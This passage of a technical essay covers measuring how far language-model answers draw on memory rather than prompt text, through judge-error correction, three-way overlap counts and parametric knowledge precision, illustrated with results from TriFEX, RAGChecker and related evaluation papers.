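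The simplest fix is to ask about each source separately. The judge would see the claim with the user message and decide whether that text states it, then do the same with the context and with the reference. Its answer about the reference could then no longer replace its answer about the prompt. In the electronics data, the user message and the context average about 400 tokens together, so the judge could read both in full, without a shortlist or triples extracted from them.

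This takes more computing time, but the evaluator does not have to repeat every check. Someone worried mainly about leaks could recheck only the claims labelled with the reference alone, which are 30 of the 100 in the tally.

A human audit should also be broken down by label. For claims labelled with the reference alone, an annotator would search the entire prompt for the fact. A random sample contains few of these claims. At the rate for the PA-RAG model with relevant documents, a sample of 256 would include about 62. If a third of them were leaks, the 95% margin of error would be about ±12 points. Drawing a fixed number of claims from each label avoids this shortage.

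If the audit finds that a third of the claims with this label are leaks, the evaluator can reduce the recorded 30 to 20. But that leak rate applies only to the data it came from. If the prompt contained hardly any of the answer's facts, the same judge would have few chances to make this error, and the leak rate would be much lower.

### Correcting the counts

A formula from epidemiology avoids this dependence by starting from the judge's error rates. In 1978 Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen addressed how to estimate how common a disease is from a test that is sometimes wrong. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* gives a short derivation, which applies directly to prompt labels.

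Sensitivity is the share of prompt-supported claims that the judge labels as such. Specificity is the share of claims absent from the prompt that it correctly leaves unlabelled. The claims that receive a prompt label are then a mixture of correct detections and false alarms:

observed share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

Solving for the true share gives the correction:

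true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the tally, the judge finds 39 of the 52 prompt-supported claims and produces no false positives, so its sensitivity is 75% and its specificity is 100%. The observed share is 39%, and dividing it by the sensitivity gives the true share, 52%. If the specificity were 90%, false positives would raise the observed share to 43.8%, but the formula would correct for them too and still give 52%.

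The formula fails when its denominator is zero. The judge is then equally likely to apply the label whether or not the claim is in the prompt, so its labels contain no information about the true share.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply the correction to language models used as judges. They estimate sensitivity and specificity from a calibration set, a sample that humans have labelled as well. The composition of this sample may differ from that of the test data, provided that the judge's error rates are the same in both. They also derive a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in those rates. Its main part is the variance of the corrected share:

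variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² × q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

Here p is the observed share among n judged claims, θ is the corrected share, q₁ is sensitivity and q₀ is specificity. The calibration set contains m₁ claims that are in the prompt and m₀ that are not. Increasing n shrinks only the first term.

Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 75% and a specificity of 95%, and humans have labelled 100 claims of each kind. Even with an unlimited number of judged claims, the corrected 52% would have a margin of error of about 7 points. Most of that margin comes from the sensitivity term, so extra labels would help more on claims that are in the prompt. Lee and colleagues recommend labelling a small pilot sample, about ten claims of each kind, to decide how to divide the rest. The true margin would be wider than the formula indicates, because the formula treats claims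 as independent and claims from the same answer are not.

An evaluator could instead check 200 randomly chosen claims by hand, without a judge, which would also give a margin of error of about 7 points. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, a set of human votes between pairs of answers. None was accurate enough for the corrected estimate to improve on a purely human count with the same number of labels. On the AlpacaEval benchmark, GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough.

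The correction also depends on using the right error rates. If all 13 lost labels belong to correct claims, the judge finds 27 of the 40 correct prompt-supported claims and all 12 of the other prompt-supported claims. Its overall sensitivity is still 75%, but using that rate to correct the count of correct prompt-supported claims gives 36 instead of 40. The evaluator needs the sensitivity for correct claims, which is 67.5%. Lee and colleagues also extend the method to more than two categories, which would allow a joint correction of all four rows of the tally. This requires estimating how often the judge mistakes each category for each of the others, and therefore more human labels.

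Comparing models is riskier still when an evaluator measures the judge's error rates on one model's answers and reuses them for another's. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested this on biology questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, where Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen2.5 7B. The raw verdicts of the judge, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting them with the shared error rates put Gemma 33 points behind, and the confidence interval for Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's was well below zero.

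This happened because the judge was much worse at assessing Gemma's answers than Qwen's. Fiedler measures a judge's quality with Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. J was 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's. The Rogan-Gladen formula divides by J, so values this small magnify any mismatch. With separate error rates for each model, the estimated difference was close to zero, but its interval ran from −64 to +53 points.

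Something similar could happen in the electronics study. The fine-tuned models have learned to write in the style of the references, so the judge may match their claims to the reference more easily than to the user's message. It may make different mistakes with the original model, which writes differently. A single accuracy figure from 256 triples cannot rule this out. Comparing the fine-tuned and original models would require the judge's error rates for each model, and preferably for each type of retrieved document.

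One alternative is prediction-powered inference, which starts from the human labels. If humans find 52% of a sample in the prompt, and the judge labels 41% of that sample and 43% of the full data as in the prompt, the basic version adds the two-point difference to the human figure, giving 54%. Fiedler cites *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) as showing that a refined version is more precise than the Rogan-Gladen formula for yes-or-no labels. In the biology comparison, the method correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated the lead at about 15 points. It also requires a labelled sample that resembles the test data. Lee and colleagues show that it becomes biased when the share of positive cases differs between the two.

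Fiedler advises evaluators to publish sensitivity, specificity and J for each model, with confidence intervals, and to draw weaker conclusions when J is low or differs between models. For TriFEX, that would mean reporting these figures separately for the user input, the context and the reference. None of these corrections can identify which claims are missing their labels, so an evaluator who learns that about 10 of the 30 apparently remembered facts are in the prompt still has to search the prompt to find them.

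## Counting the overlap between reference, context and user input

Once every claim has its labels, an evaluator can count the overlap between the three texts, and a Venn diagram makes this easier. A rectangle holds every claim in the answer. Inside it, three overlapping circles hold the claims supported by the reference (R), the context (C) and the user input (U) respectively. Each claim is either in or out of each circle, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 regions. Seven are inside the circles, and the eighth, "none", is the part of the rectangle outside all three. This region is easy to forget if the diagram shows only the circles.

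### The eight regions

The table divides the 100 claims of the invented answer among the regions, assuming the judge made no labelling errors. The examples for "U only", "C and U" and "none" are made up, and the others come from the spectrum analyzer item.

| Region | Claims | Example | Possible explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| R, C and U | 10 | 12-bit converter | Copying from either text, or memory |
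| R and U | 15 | Mains or battery power | Copying from the request, or memory |
| R and C | 15 | Digital down converter | Copying from the document, or memory |
| R only | 20 | Use in medical imaging | Memory, a good guess, or an inference from the prompt |
| C only | 6 | Converter's part number | Copying or memory; the claim may be true |
| U only | 4 | The user's budget | Copying, perhaps of a user's mistake, or a guess |
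| C and U | 2 | A size limit | Copying from either text, or memory |
| None | 28 | A touchscreen | Invention, or a true fact that all three texts omit |

Every row has more than one explanation. Only "R only" and "none" rule out direct copying, since the prompt does not state those claims.

A fine-tuner hopes for a large R-only region, while someone building a RAG system may want it empty. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) uses the RAG builder's standard. Its 1,000 test questions include 18 "knowledge-gap" questions that the systems were supposed to decline, and a factually correct answer to one of these loses as many points as a wrong answer. Over three rounds, the Gemini system answered these questions 53 times out of 54, and 33 of those answers were factually correct.

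The 12 claims that appear in the prompt but not in the reference all lower precision, although some may be true. The converter's part number, for example, is correct but missing from the reference. A value that the user mistyped and the model repeated would appear in the same part of the diagram.

The "None" category can also contain conclusions that the model drew from several facts in the prompt. The diagram doesn't show facts that the answer omits, so an evaluator still needs to measure recall to find them.

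### Why the circles do not add up

Circle C contains 15 + 10 + 6 + 2 = 33 claims, and circle U contains 15 + 10 + 4 + 2 = 31. Together they seem to make 64, but the prompt states only 52 of the claims. The difference is the 12 claims that lie in both circles, 10 that the reference supports and 2 that it does not. Adding the totals counts them twice:

claims in the prompt = 33 + 31 − 12 = 52

The same subtraction works on published figures. When Oestreich and colleagues gave relevant documents to the 7B model before fine-tuning, the context supported 30.8% of its triples and the user input 37.0%, which add up to 67.8%. But only 57.3% of the triples were in the prompt, so 10.5% must have been in both the context and the user input.

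Separate scores for each text therefore don't show how many claims both texts support. *RAG-Zeval* (2025) describes the usual practice, in which an answer is correct if the reference answer supports its claims and faithful if the retrieved passages do. The invented answer is 60% correct and 33% faithful by these measures. Those scores would be the same with anywhere from 0 to 33 claims in both R and C, and the actual number is 25.

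Checking claims against only one text leaves even more questions unanswered. In *DS@GT ARC at LongEval*, Michaels and Johnson (2026) gave GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 ten documents for each scientific question. A judge model found 56% of GPT-5.5's claims and 55% of Claude's in the documents, compared with 74% for a standard RAG system built on the smaller Gemma 4 31B. Michaels and Johnson concluded that the two larger models had answered mainly from pre-trained knowledge.

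The counts don't fully support that conclusion. More than half of the claims were in the documents, so "mainly" is correct only if the models also remembered many of those claims. Because this check used no reference, the remaining 44 or 45% combines "R only" with "none" and may include both correct recall and invention.

### Overlap shares in TriFEX

The overlap share is the proportion of reference-supported claims that the prompt also states. In the tally, this is 40 of the 60 claims, or 67%. Counting only the context, it is 25 of the 60, or 42%.

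Papers rarely print this number, but a reader can often derive it. TriFEX reports self-knowledge (SK), the share of all generated claims that the reference supports and the prompt lacks. Dividing SK by precision gives the proportion of correct claims that are absent from the prompt, and the rest is the overlap:

overlap share = 1 − SK / precision

For the tally, the formula gives 1 − 20/60, or 67% again. The next table applies it to the results of Oestreich and colleagues, whose paper does not report these shares. "Noisy" context mixes relevant and random passages.

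| Model | No context | Relevant | Irrelevant | Noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, not fine-tuned | 36% | 59% | 42% | 59% |
| 7B, fine-tuned with PA-RAG | 38% | 65% | 41% | 60% |
| 72B, not fine-tuned | 33% | 53% | 38% | 53% |

Even with no retrieved documents, the user's message contains at least a third of the correct claims. Relevant documents raise the share to more than half for all three models. In their appendix, Oestreich and colleagues use Venn diagrams for each model and retrieval condition to show that much of this overlap can still be recovered from the user input, whatever the documents contain. For the 7B model before fine-tuning, the user input supports between 37 and 40% of all claims in every condition.

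They also found a little overlap between the reference and documents chosen at random. Random documents supported 9.5% of all the claims that the original 7B model wrote in that condition. The model may have copied some of these claims, but others probably match by chance, because electronics descriptions have a lot in common.

When there is no context, the published figures are enough to reconstruct the whole diagram for the original 7B model:

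| Region | Share of generated triples |
|---|---|
| R only | 32.9% |
| R and U | 18.8% |
| U only | 20.5% |
| None | 27.9% |

The U-only region is suspiciously large, given that each user message is a shortened version of the reference. The judge was told to list as little evidence as possible, which could have produced many of these labels. If all the U-only triples belonged in "R and U", the overlap share would be 54% instead of 36%. That is an extreme case, but it suggests the derived shares are more likely too low than too high.

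When the prompt includes documents, we can no longer calculate the counts for all eight regions from TriFEX's summary figures. We can still separate four groups: correct claims absent from the prompt, correct claims in the prompt, other claims in the prompt, and claims that are neither correct nor in the prompt. These groups are enough to re-examine what fine-tuning changed.

With relevant documents in the prompt, PA-RAG fine-tuning improved precision almost entirely by adding to the share of correct claims also found in the prompt, which rose from 32% to 44% of the answer. Correct claims absent from the prompt rose only from 22% to 24%. The fine-tuned model also wrote much less, so the same share represents fewer claims. Converting the shares to triples per 100 reference triples therefore changes the initial impression that the model mostly got better at copying.

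| Group | Before fine-tuning | After PA-RAG |
|---|---|---|
| R only | 30 | 24 |
| R and prompt | 44 | 45 |
| Prompt only | 35 | 24 |
| None | 28 | 8 |
| Total | 137 | 101 |

After fine-tuning, the number of correct claims found in the prompt hardly changed, while the number of correct claims not found there fell. Precision rose because the fine-tuned model left out most of the claims that no text supports and about a third of those that only the prompt supports. The gain in precision therefore doesn't measure how many new facts the model learned, though a shorter answer doesn't mean that it knows less.

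### Overlap shares in RAGChecker

RAGChecker defines SK using only the context, so the same formula gives a context-only overlap share. Ru and colleagues tested GPT-4 with two search methods, the keyword method BM25 and the embedding model E5-Mistral. With BM25, precision was 61.0% and SK was 3.4%, giving an overlap share of about 94%. With E5-Mistral, precision was 62.0% and SK was 1.4%, giving a share of about 98%.

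For BM25, the other published metrics give the remaining overlap between reference and context. About 58% of GPT-4's claims were in both the reference and the context, 3% in the reference only, 30% in the context only and 9% in neither. The shares are much higher than TriFEX's, partly because these systems received far more retrieved text than the electronics models did.

Better search also increases the overlap. *Fine-grained Claim-level RAG Benchmark for Law* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) applied RAGChecker's metrics to questions about European data protection law in English and Luxembourg civil law in French. For a small Llama model using BM25, the derived overlap share is 95% in English and 86% in French. The retrieved passages contained 83% of the reference's claims in English but only 65% in French, so the model had fewer correct claims to copy in French. A difference in overlap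 share between two RAG systems may therefore be due more to their search components than to their language models.

The RAGChecker shares are ratios of averages, because Ru and colleagues average each metric over questions and then over datasets. Such a ratio can differ from the share calculated over all correct claims pooled together. Suppose one answer contains two claims, both correct and absent from the context, and another contains 20 claims, of which 10 are correct, all of them in the context. Average precision is 75% and average SK is 50%, so the formula gives an overlap share of 33%, although the context contains 10 of the 12 correct claims, or 83%. With SK as low as 1 to 3%, the true overlap is very probably still high, but the difference between 94% and 98% is less reliable.

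Definitions of self-knowledge also vary. *MRAG-Suite* (2025), which evaluates retrieval of images as well as text, calculates it as a share of supported claims instead of all claims. For the invented answer, self-knowledge would be 20% by TriFEX's definition and 35% by RAGChecker's. Dividing RAGChecker's 35 claims by the 60 correct ones, as *MRAG-Suite* does, would give 58%.

### Earlier scores that included the input

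Researchers had to deal with overlap between input and reference well before RAG. In text simplification, a system rewrites a sentence in plainer language, and a good rewrite keeps much of the original. A system that changes nothing can therefore match the references very well. In *Optimizing Statistical Machine Translation for Text Simplification*, Xu, Napoles and colleagues (2016) compared outputs with eight human rewrites of each sentence. Unchanged sentences scored 99.05 out of 100 on BLEU, a standard measure of shared word sequences, because almost every phrase appeared in at least one rewrite. When they tuned a system to maximise BLEU, it learned to leave its input unchanged.

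Their replacement, SARI, compares sequences of one to four words in the input (I), the output (O) and the references (R), and scores three operations:

- keep: sequences in O, R and I;
- add: sequences in O and R but not in I;
- delete: sequences in I but in neither O nor R.

The final score is the average of F1 for keeping, F1 for adding and precision for deleting. The unchanged sentences scored 26.05. *GRS* (2022) reports the components of such a score on another dataset, where copying the input scores 36.72 for keeping and zero for both adding and deleting, an average of 12.24.

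In the tally, "keep" corresponds to the 40 correct claims that the prompt states and "add" to the 20 that it lacks. SARI rewards both but scores them separately, so copying alone cannot earn a high score for adding. It also treats kept words as copied from the input. That is reasonable in simplification, where the system rewrites a given sentence, but much less so for facts that a model may have memorised. Deletion has no counterpart in a diagram of generated claims because it concerns material that the output omits.

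Even so, trivial edits can score well on SARI. *Revisiting non-English Text Simplification* (2023) reports high scores for a baseline that copies the sentence and cuts off the last 20% of its words. SARI remains in use, for example in *Evaluating Small Decoder-Only Language Models for Grammar Correction and Text Simplification* (2026).

Paraphrasing calls for a harsher treatment of overlap, since a paraphrase that repeats the original is useless. iBLEU, an older measure that Xu and colleagues built on, subtracts some of the output's similarity to the input:

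iBLEU = 0.9 × BLEU(O, R) − 0.1 × BLEU(O, I)

A factuality score with this form would penalise a model for repeating the correct sampling rate from the prompt.

PARENT, by contrast, rewards agreement with the input. Dhingra, Faruqui and colleagues designed it for systems that turn a table of facts into a sentence (*Handling Divergent Reference Texts when Evaluating Table-to-Text Generation*, 2019). Their main dataset, WikiBio, pairs tables with the opening text of Wikipedia biographies, and 62% of these references contain information that the table lacks. For example, the fact that the drummer Michael Dahlquist played in the band Silkworm appears in his reference but not in his table.

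PARENT's precision accepts a phrase if either the reference or the table supports it:

credit = probability that it is in R + probability that it is not in R × w

Here w is the estimated probability that the table supports the phrase. If the prompt replaced the table, the invented answer's precision would rise from 60% to 72%, because the 12 claims that only the prompt supports would count as correct. PARENT's recall gives little weight to reference phrases that the table doesn't support, so leaving out Silkworm barely lowers a system's recall.

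If a system mentions Silkworm anyway, Dhingra and colleagues count it as correct, because they consider a system highly unlikely to produce the name when the table lacks it. This assumes that the R-only region is nearly empty. That was plausible for systems trained only on WikiBio, but a large language model trained on Wikipedia may well produce the band's name from its training data.

Their human judges, by contrast, were told to treat information missing from the table as a fault even if it was true. PARENT still matched the judges' ranking of different types of system much better than BLEU did, with a correlation of 0.91 compared with 0.55. This doesn't settle how to score R-only claims, because the conflict between the two rules would hardly have affected the result if the systems seldom produced such claims.

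In *When Context Leads but Parametric Memory Follows in Large Language Models*, Tao, Hiatt and colleagues (2024) tried to divide whole answers between context and parametric memory. They broke 200 Wikipedia articles into single-fact sentences, gave nine models between 2 and 50 of these sentences about a topic, and asked them to describe the topic. They classed each sentence in an answer as contextual knowledge if the context entailed it, and as parametric knowledge otherwise. With 30 or more sentences of context, about two-thirds of the average answer was contextual and one-third parametric.

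This rule assigns all of the overlap to the context. For the invented answer, it would count 52 claims as contextual and 48 as parametric, including the 28 that no text supports. Tao and colleagues do check the parametric sentences against Wikipedia afterwards to find the false ones.

They also deliberately chose articles that the models had probably seen in training. When they gave the models no context, answers on the five topics they compared were still very similar to the withheld sentences. So the models could have written at least some of the "contextual" two-thirds from memory. The two-thirds is best read as an upper limit on what came from the context, apart from errors in the entailment check.

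*Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations* (2025) uses a similar rule but adds a second run without the context. It treats tokens that appear in the context as contextual, and uses the tokens the model is most likely to produce in the second run as a stand-in for parametric knowledge. Some tokens will meet both conditions, and these are the same ambiguous cases as before.

### Reporting a diagram

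A useful report gives the number of claims in each of the eight regions, the number of answers and the number of reference claims. Percentages alone would not have shown the change in answer length after PA-RAG fine-tuning. Readers can also use the counts to calculate whichever version of self-knowledge or overlap they need.

The conditions matter as much as the counts. They include which documents were in the prompt, how long they were, whether the judge checked the user's message, and what the instructions said. When Tao and colleagues told the models to use only the provided context, the parametric part of the answers almost disappeared. The models' weights hadn't changed, so this drop doesn't measure what they had learned.

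Evaluators should report the "None" category separately. Averaged over the four retrieval conditions, it contained about 22% of the original 7B model's triples, 27% of the 72B model's and 10 to 14% of the fine-tuned models'. Ideally, evaluators would also check a sample of these claims against outside sources to estimate how many are true.

An overlap share is a poor substitute for the full diagram, because it leaves out every claim that the reference does not support. Oestreich and colleagues gave irrelevant documents to a fine-tuned model that had trained only with relevant ones. Its precision fell to 31%, yet its derived overlap share was 43%, almost the same as the original model's 42%. The overlap share missed the claims that only the prompt supports, which made up 45% of the fine-tuned model's output, compared with 28% of the original's. The fine-tuned model was evidently copying from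 documents unrelated to the request.

Finally, each number needs a margin of error. The Wilson interval, a standard method for proportions, is 54 to 77% for the tally's overlap share (40 out of 60) and about 0.6 to 7% for the "C and U" region (2 claims out of 100). These intervals treat claims from the same answer as independent, so they are too narrow if used to describe the model in general.

Resampling whole answers avoids this mistake. The evaluator draws answers at random with replacement, keeps all the claims in each, recalculates the regions and repeats this many times. The middle 95% of the results forms the interval. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* resamples questions this way 10,000 times. To compare models, the evaluator should draw the same prompts for each one. Dhingra and colleagues did this by resampling each table together with every system's text for it.

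TriFEX's overlap shares come from 128 prompts per condition and have no such intervals. If SK and precision each vary independently by about one point between runs, the derived shares vary by roughly two points. The rise from 36% to 59% when the original 7B model receives relevant documents is far larger than that, but the rise from 36% to 38% after PA-RAG fine-tuning could easily be noise.

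## Scoring only the claims absent from the prompt

One way to keep copied facts out of a knowledge score is to discard every claim that also appears in the prompt and score only the rest. In the invented answer, this removes 52 of the 100 claims, and the reference supports 20 of the remaining 48. Oestreich and colleagues proposed a measure of this kind, parametric knowledge precision (PKP).

### Three measures from three counts

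Let N be the number of claims in an answer, A the number absent from the prompt, and K the number that are absent from the prompt and supported by the reference. Then:

self-knowledge (SK) = K / N

parametric rate (PR) = A / N

parametric knowledge precision (PKP) = K / A

For the tally, SK is 20/100 (20%), PR is 48/100 (48%), and PKP is 20/48 (41.7%). If the judge misses a quarter of the prompt labels, as in the earlier example, PKP rises to 30/61 (49.2%).

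SK is the product of the other two measures, because A cancels:

PKP × PR = (K / A) × (A / N) = K / N = SK

This holds whenever at least one claim is absent from the prompt. If the prompt states every claim, SK and PR are zero and PKP is undefined.

Two models can have the same SK but differ greatly in accuracy. Suppose one model writes 48 claims that aren't in the prompt and another writes 21, and the reference supports 20 of each model's claims. Both have an SK of 20%, but their PKPs are 42% and 95%.

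Ru and colleagues, who introduced SK for RAG systems meant to rely on their documents, treat a low value as good.

### Five training sets and four kinds of context

Oestreich and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Their five training sets contained the same requests and references and differed only in the documents that came with them.

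| Training set | Documents in the training prompts |
|---|---|
| Without context | None |
| Relevant | The text from which the item was made |
| RAFT | One noisy and one irrelevant version of each prompt |
| PA-RAG | One relevant and one irrelevant version |
| All | One version of each of the four kinds |

Relevant context was at most three chunks of 128 tokens, and irrelevant context was three chunks chosen at random. Training covered every item twice for the first four models and four times for the last, so some of the last model's advantage may come from longer training.

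Two of the sets are named after earlier recipes. In *RAFT* (Zhang, Patil and colleagues, 2024), some training questions come with the document that contains the answer, mixed with distracting ones. The others come with distracting documents only, which is meant to force the model to memorise. Bhushan, Nandwani and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Knowledge Injection into Large Language Models via Diverse Augmentation*, object that a model trained this way may memorise some parts of a document collection and only learn to look up the others. Their recipe, PA-RAG, uses several paraphrased answers to each question, 4.6 on average, and spreads them over both kinds of context. The electronics version of PA-RAG keeps both kinds of context but repeats a single reference for each request.

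Each model answered 1,000 held-out requests under four conditions: no context, relevant context, irrelevant context and noisy context. TriFEX scored 128 answers per condition. The table gives SK, PR and PKP, in that order, as percentages.

| Model | No context | Relevant | Irrelevant | Noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, not fine-tuned | 33 / 61 / 54 | 22 / 43 / 51 | 30 / 51 / 58 | 22 / 38 / 57 |
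| 7B, without context | 44 / 57 / 77 | 28 / 38 / 74 | 40 / 52 / 78 | 28 / 37 / 76 |
| 7B, relevant | 41 / 56 / 73 | 27 / 36 / 75 | 18 / 41 / 44 | 28 / 37 / 75 |
| 7B, RAFT | 40 / 55 / 73 | 23 / 32 / 74 | 45 / 57 / 80 | 28 / 36 / 78 |
| 7B, PA-RAG | 42 / 54 / 76 | 24 / 32 / 75 | 41 / 52 / 79 | 27 / 36 / 75 |
| 7B, all | 44 / 57 / 76 | 28 / 38 / 74 | 42 / 55 / 77 | 28 / 36 / 76 |
| 72B, not fine-tuned | 34 / 65 / 51 | 25 / 50 / 51 | 30 / 60 / 49 | 24 / 47 / 51 |

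With one exception, the fine-tuned models have a PKP of 73 to 80%, compared with 51 to 58% for the original model. That gap is far larger than the variation between runs. The training recipes mostly differ by a few points, and with 128 answers per condition, many of those differences could be noise.

The fine-tuned models also did well on F1 against the reference. PA-RAG scored highest with relevant documents, at 68.8, and the model trained on all four kinds scored highest in the other three conditions, at about 70. The 72B model scored between 63 and 68.

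### Why SK changes with the documents

SK is higher when the prompt contains no documents or irrelevant ones, and lower when it contains relevant or noisy ones. One sentence in the paper reverses this, but the published values clearly show the pattern described here. For example, the original model's SK falls from 33% without documents to 22% with relevant ones, although its weights are the same.

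To find out which component caused the changes, Oestreich and colleagues took logarithms, which turn the product into a sum:

log SK = log PKP + log PR

The variance of log SK then splits into the variance of each part plus a term for how the two vary together. PR accounted for about 75% of the variation between conditions and PKP for about 19%. The researchers concluded that SK mostly reflects how often a model expresses internal knowledge, and that PKP is the steadier measure of whether that knowledge is correct.

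Comparing each of the five fine-tuned models with itself across the four conditions reproduces this split from the published values. Nearly all of PKP's 19% then comes from a single result, the exception in the table. Without that model, PKP accounts for only about 1% of the variation and PR for about 90%, so apart from one severe failure, PKP is even steadier than the 19% suggests.

PR is a more doubtful measure of how often a model expresses its knowledge. Adding a document that states facts already in the answer automatically lowers PR. Without documents, 61% of the original model's claims were absent from the user's message, compared with 63% with relevant documents. PR nevertheless fell to 43% because the documents stated many of these claims. The model may have switched from recalling those facts to copying them, or it may have written much the same description both times.

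In the tally, if the evaluator ignores the context and leaves the answer unchanged, 21 claims stated only in the context now count as absent from the prompt, and 15 of them are correct. SK rises from 20% to 35%, PR from 48% to 69%, and PKP from 42% to 51% (35/69).

### The model trained only with relevant documents

The exception is the model trained only with relevant documents, which then copied from irrelevant ones. In that condition its F1 was 31.7, compared with 59.1 for the original model, and its PKP fell to 44%. It drew 39% of its claims from the irrelevant documents, compared with 3 to 6% for the other fine-tuned models. Only 21% of its claims agreed with the user's message.

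Nothing in training required this model to check whether a document fitted the request. Bhushan and colleagues predict this sort of failure, because a model trained on prompts that always contain the answer learns to rely on the prompt and may not memorise the facts at all.

However, the same model had a PKP of 73% with no documents and 75% with noisy ones, and its weights still held the same knowledge when it read the irrelevant documents. Oestreich and colleagues suggest that misleading context interfered with its parametric knowledge, but a simpler explanation is that it was often describing the wrong device. If the documents concern a motor controller and the request concerns a spectrum analyzer, the model may add true facts about motor controllers. The spectrum analyzer's reference will not support them, so PKP will fall.

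A low PKP can therefore mean that a model applied its knowledge to the wrong subject. PKP removes the effect of how many claims the prompt states, but it still depends on how the prompt steers the answer.

Older metrics did not detect the failure. ROUGE-1, which counts words shared with the reference, was 3.8 points higher than for the original model, and BERTScore, which compares texts using embeddings, did not change. Oestreich and colleagues think the wrong facts did not lower these scores because the answers' wording still resembled the learned references.

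### Known facts that PKP leaves out

PKP does not measure whether a model knows a fact that the prompt states. Models A and B from the earlier example wrote the same answer, but A had learned all 60 of the correct facts and B only 20. Discarding the claims in the prompt removes the 40 facts that only A had learned, so both models have a PKP of 41.7%.

Discarding these facts may bias the score, because they probably aren't a random sample of what a model knows. A converter's resolution and sampling rate are the facts most likely to appear in a request, in a manufacturer's text and in the model's training data. *PAIRS* (2025) gives some support for this pattern. It separated questions that a model could answer directly from those that required retrieval. The model did substantially better on the first group, with or without documents, which the paper interpreted as a sign that those questions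 were simpler. If prompts tend to contain the well-known facts, PKP tests a model on the more obscure facts that remain.

The number of claims absent from the prompt can also be small. For the tally, the 95% Wilson interval for 20 out of 48 is 29% to 56%, and it would be wider if the prompt stated more of the answer. In Ru and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4 made about 12 claims per answer, and on average fewer than one of them was missing from the passages retrieved by the better of the two search methods.

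### A different set of claims in each condition

PKP scores a different set of claims when the documents change, so the original 7B model's scores of 51% with relevant documents and 58% with irrelevant ones are not directly comparable. Relevant documents state many facts that the reference also contains, so excluding the claims found in them tends to remove correct claims and leave guesses.

RAGChecker's results show this more clearly, since Ru and colleagues ran the same four models on the same questions with two search methods. They report SK and also hallucination, their name for the share of claims that neither the reference nor the context supports. Dividing SK by the sum of the two gives a version of PKP that checks only the context:

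| Model | BM25 search | E5-Mistral search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 28% | 20% |
| Llama 3 70B | 25% | 20% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 23% | 17% |
| Llama 3 8B | 16% | 11% |

These are ratios of averages, and some are calculated from an SK below 1%, so the exact values are rough. But the score drops for every model when the search improves. E5-Mistral found passages containing 84% of the reference's claims, compared with 74% for BM25. The models were the same with both retrievers, but better documents made them look less knowledgeable, probably because more of the correct claims appeared in the context and were excluded from the calculation.

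Comparing two models in the same condition avoids part of this problem, but the claims being scored still differ between models. One model may add three facts to the prompt's material, all easy to get right, while another adds thirty, including harder ones.

The 72B model's PKP is below the original 7B model's in all four conditions, though only slightly with relevant documents. Yet it wrote more correct material that the prompt lacked. With relevant documents, it produced about 43 such triples for every 100 in the reference, compared with 30 for the original 7B model. Some of the 43 may be repetitions, but the lower PKP is still not a reason to conclude that the larger model knows less about electronics.

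A fairer comparison would fix the list of facts in advance. *Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025) does this for short questions. It first identifies the questions that a model answers correctly from the question alone, then measures accuracy on those questions with correct, wrong and irrelevant documents. Any fall in accuracy is therefore on facts that the model had already produced without help. Building such a list requires a closed-book test, whereas PKP is attractive because it needs only the answers an evaluator already has.

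### True claims that the reference omits

PKP counts as errors the 28 claims in the tally that no text supports. If 7 of them are true, the share of correct claims among the 48 rises from 42% to 56%, and if 14 are true, it rises to 71%.

Omissions from the reference could affect models unequally. Fine-tuning teaches a model what GPT-4o tends to include in a project description, so the fine-tuned models may include facts that the reference mentions, while the original model may include equally true facts that GPT-4o would have left out. That would raise the fine-tuned models' PKP without any new knowledge of electronics.

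Radiology has a similar problem, because a radiologist's report may omit a real finding. In *RadMatch*, Corbière, Machado and colleagues (2026) found that most models for describing CT scans made more significant errors than a fixed template that called every scan normal. They then tested how much such omissions could affect their conclusions. On two of the datasets, even the most favourable result could tie with the template only if 43 to 69% of its unsupported claims did not count as errors.

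The same calculation works for PKP. With relevant documents, the original 7B model has a PKP of 51% and PA-RAG has 75%. For the original to match PA-RAG, about 49% of its claims outside all three texts would have to be true, and none of PA-RAG's. A difference that large seems unlikely, but a smaller one could explain some of the gap. Checking a few hundred of these claims against datasheets and textbooks would give a much better estimate.

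### Results on an electrical engineering test

Oestreich and colleagues also tested the models on the electrical engineering questions from MMLU, a large multiple-choice benchmark. The scores on these questions do not depend on the project descriptions or on TriFEX's judge.

| Model | Accuracy | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 7B, not fine-tuned | 53.8% | 4.2 |
| 7B, relevant | 64.1% | 4.0 |
| 7B, PA-RAG | 66.2% | 3.9 |
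| 7B, all | 67.6% | 3.9 |
| 7B, RAFT | 68.3% | 3.9 |
| 7B, without context | 69.0% | 3.8 |
| 72B, not fine-tuned | 64.8% | 4.0 |

All five fine-tuned models improved, by 10 to 15 points. The percentages and standard errors imply a test of 145 questions, so the best model answered 100 correctly and the original model 78. If the errors were independent, each gain would have a standard error of a little under 6 points, making the largest gain about 2.7 standard errors and the smallest about 1.8. Because all the models answered the same questions, comparing them question by question would probably be more precise. The five gains also share one baseline, so an unlucky result for the original model would inflate all of them.

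The order of the fine-tuned models fits Bhushan and colleagues' argument, since the model that never saw documents in training did best and the one that always saw the right document did worst. But those two are only seven questions apart, well within the margin of error.

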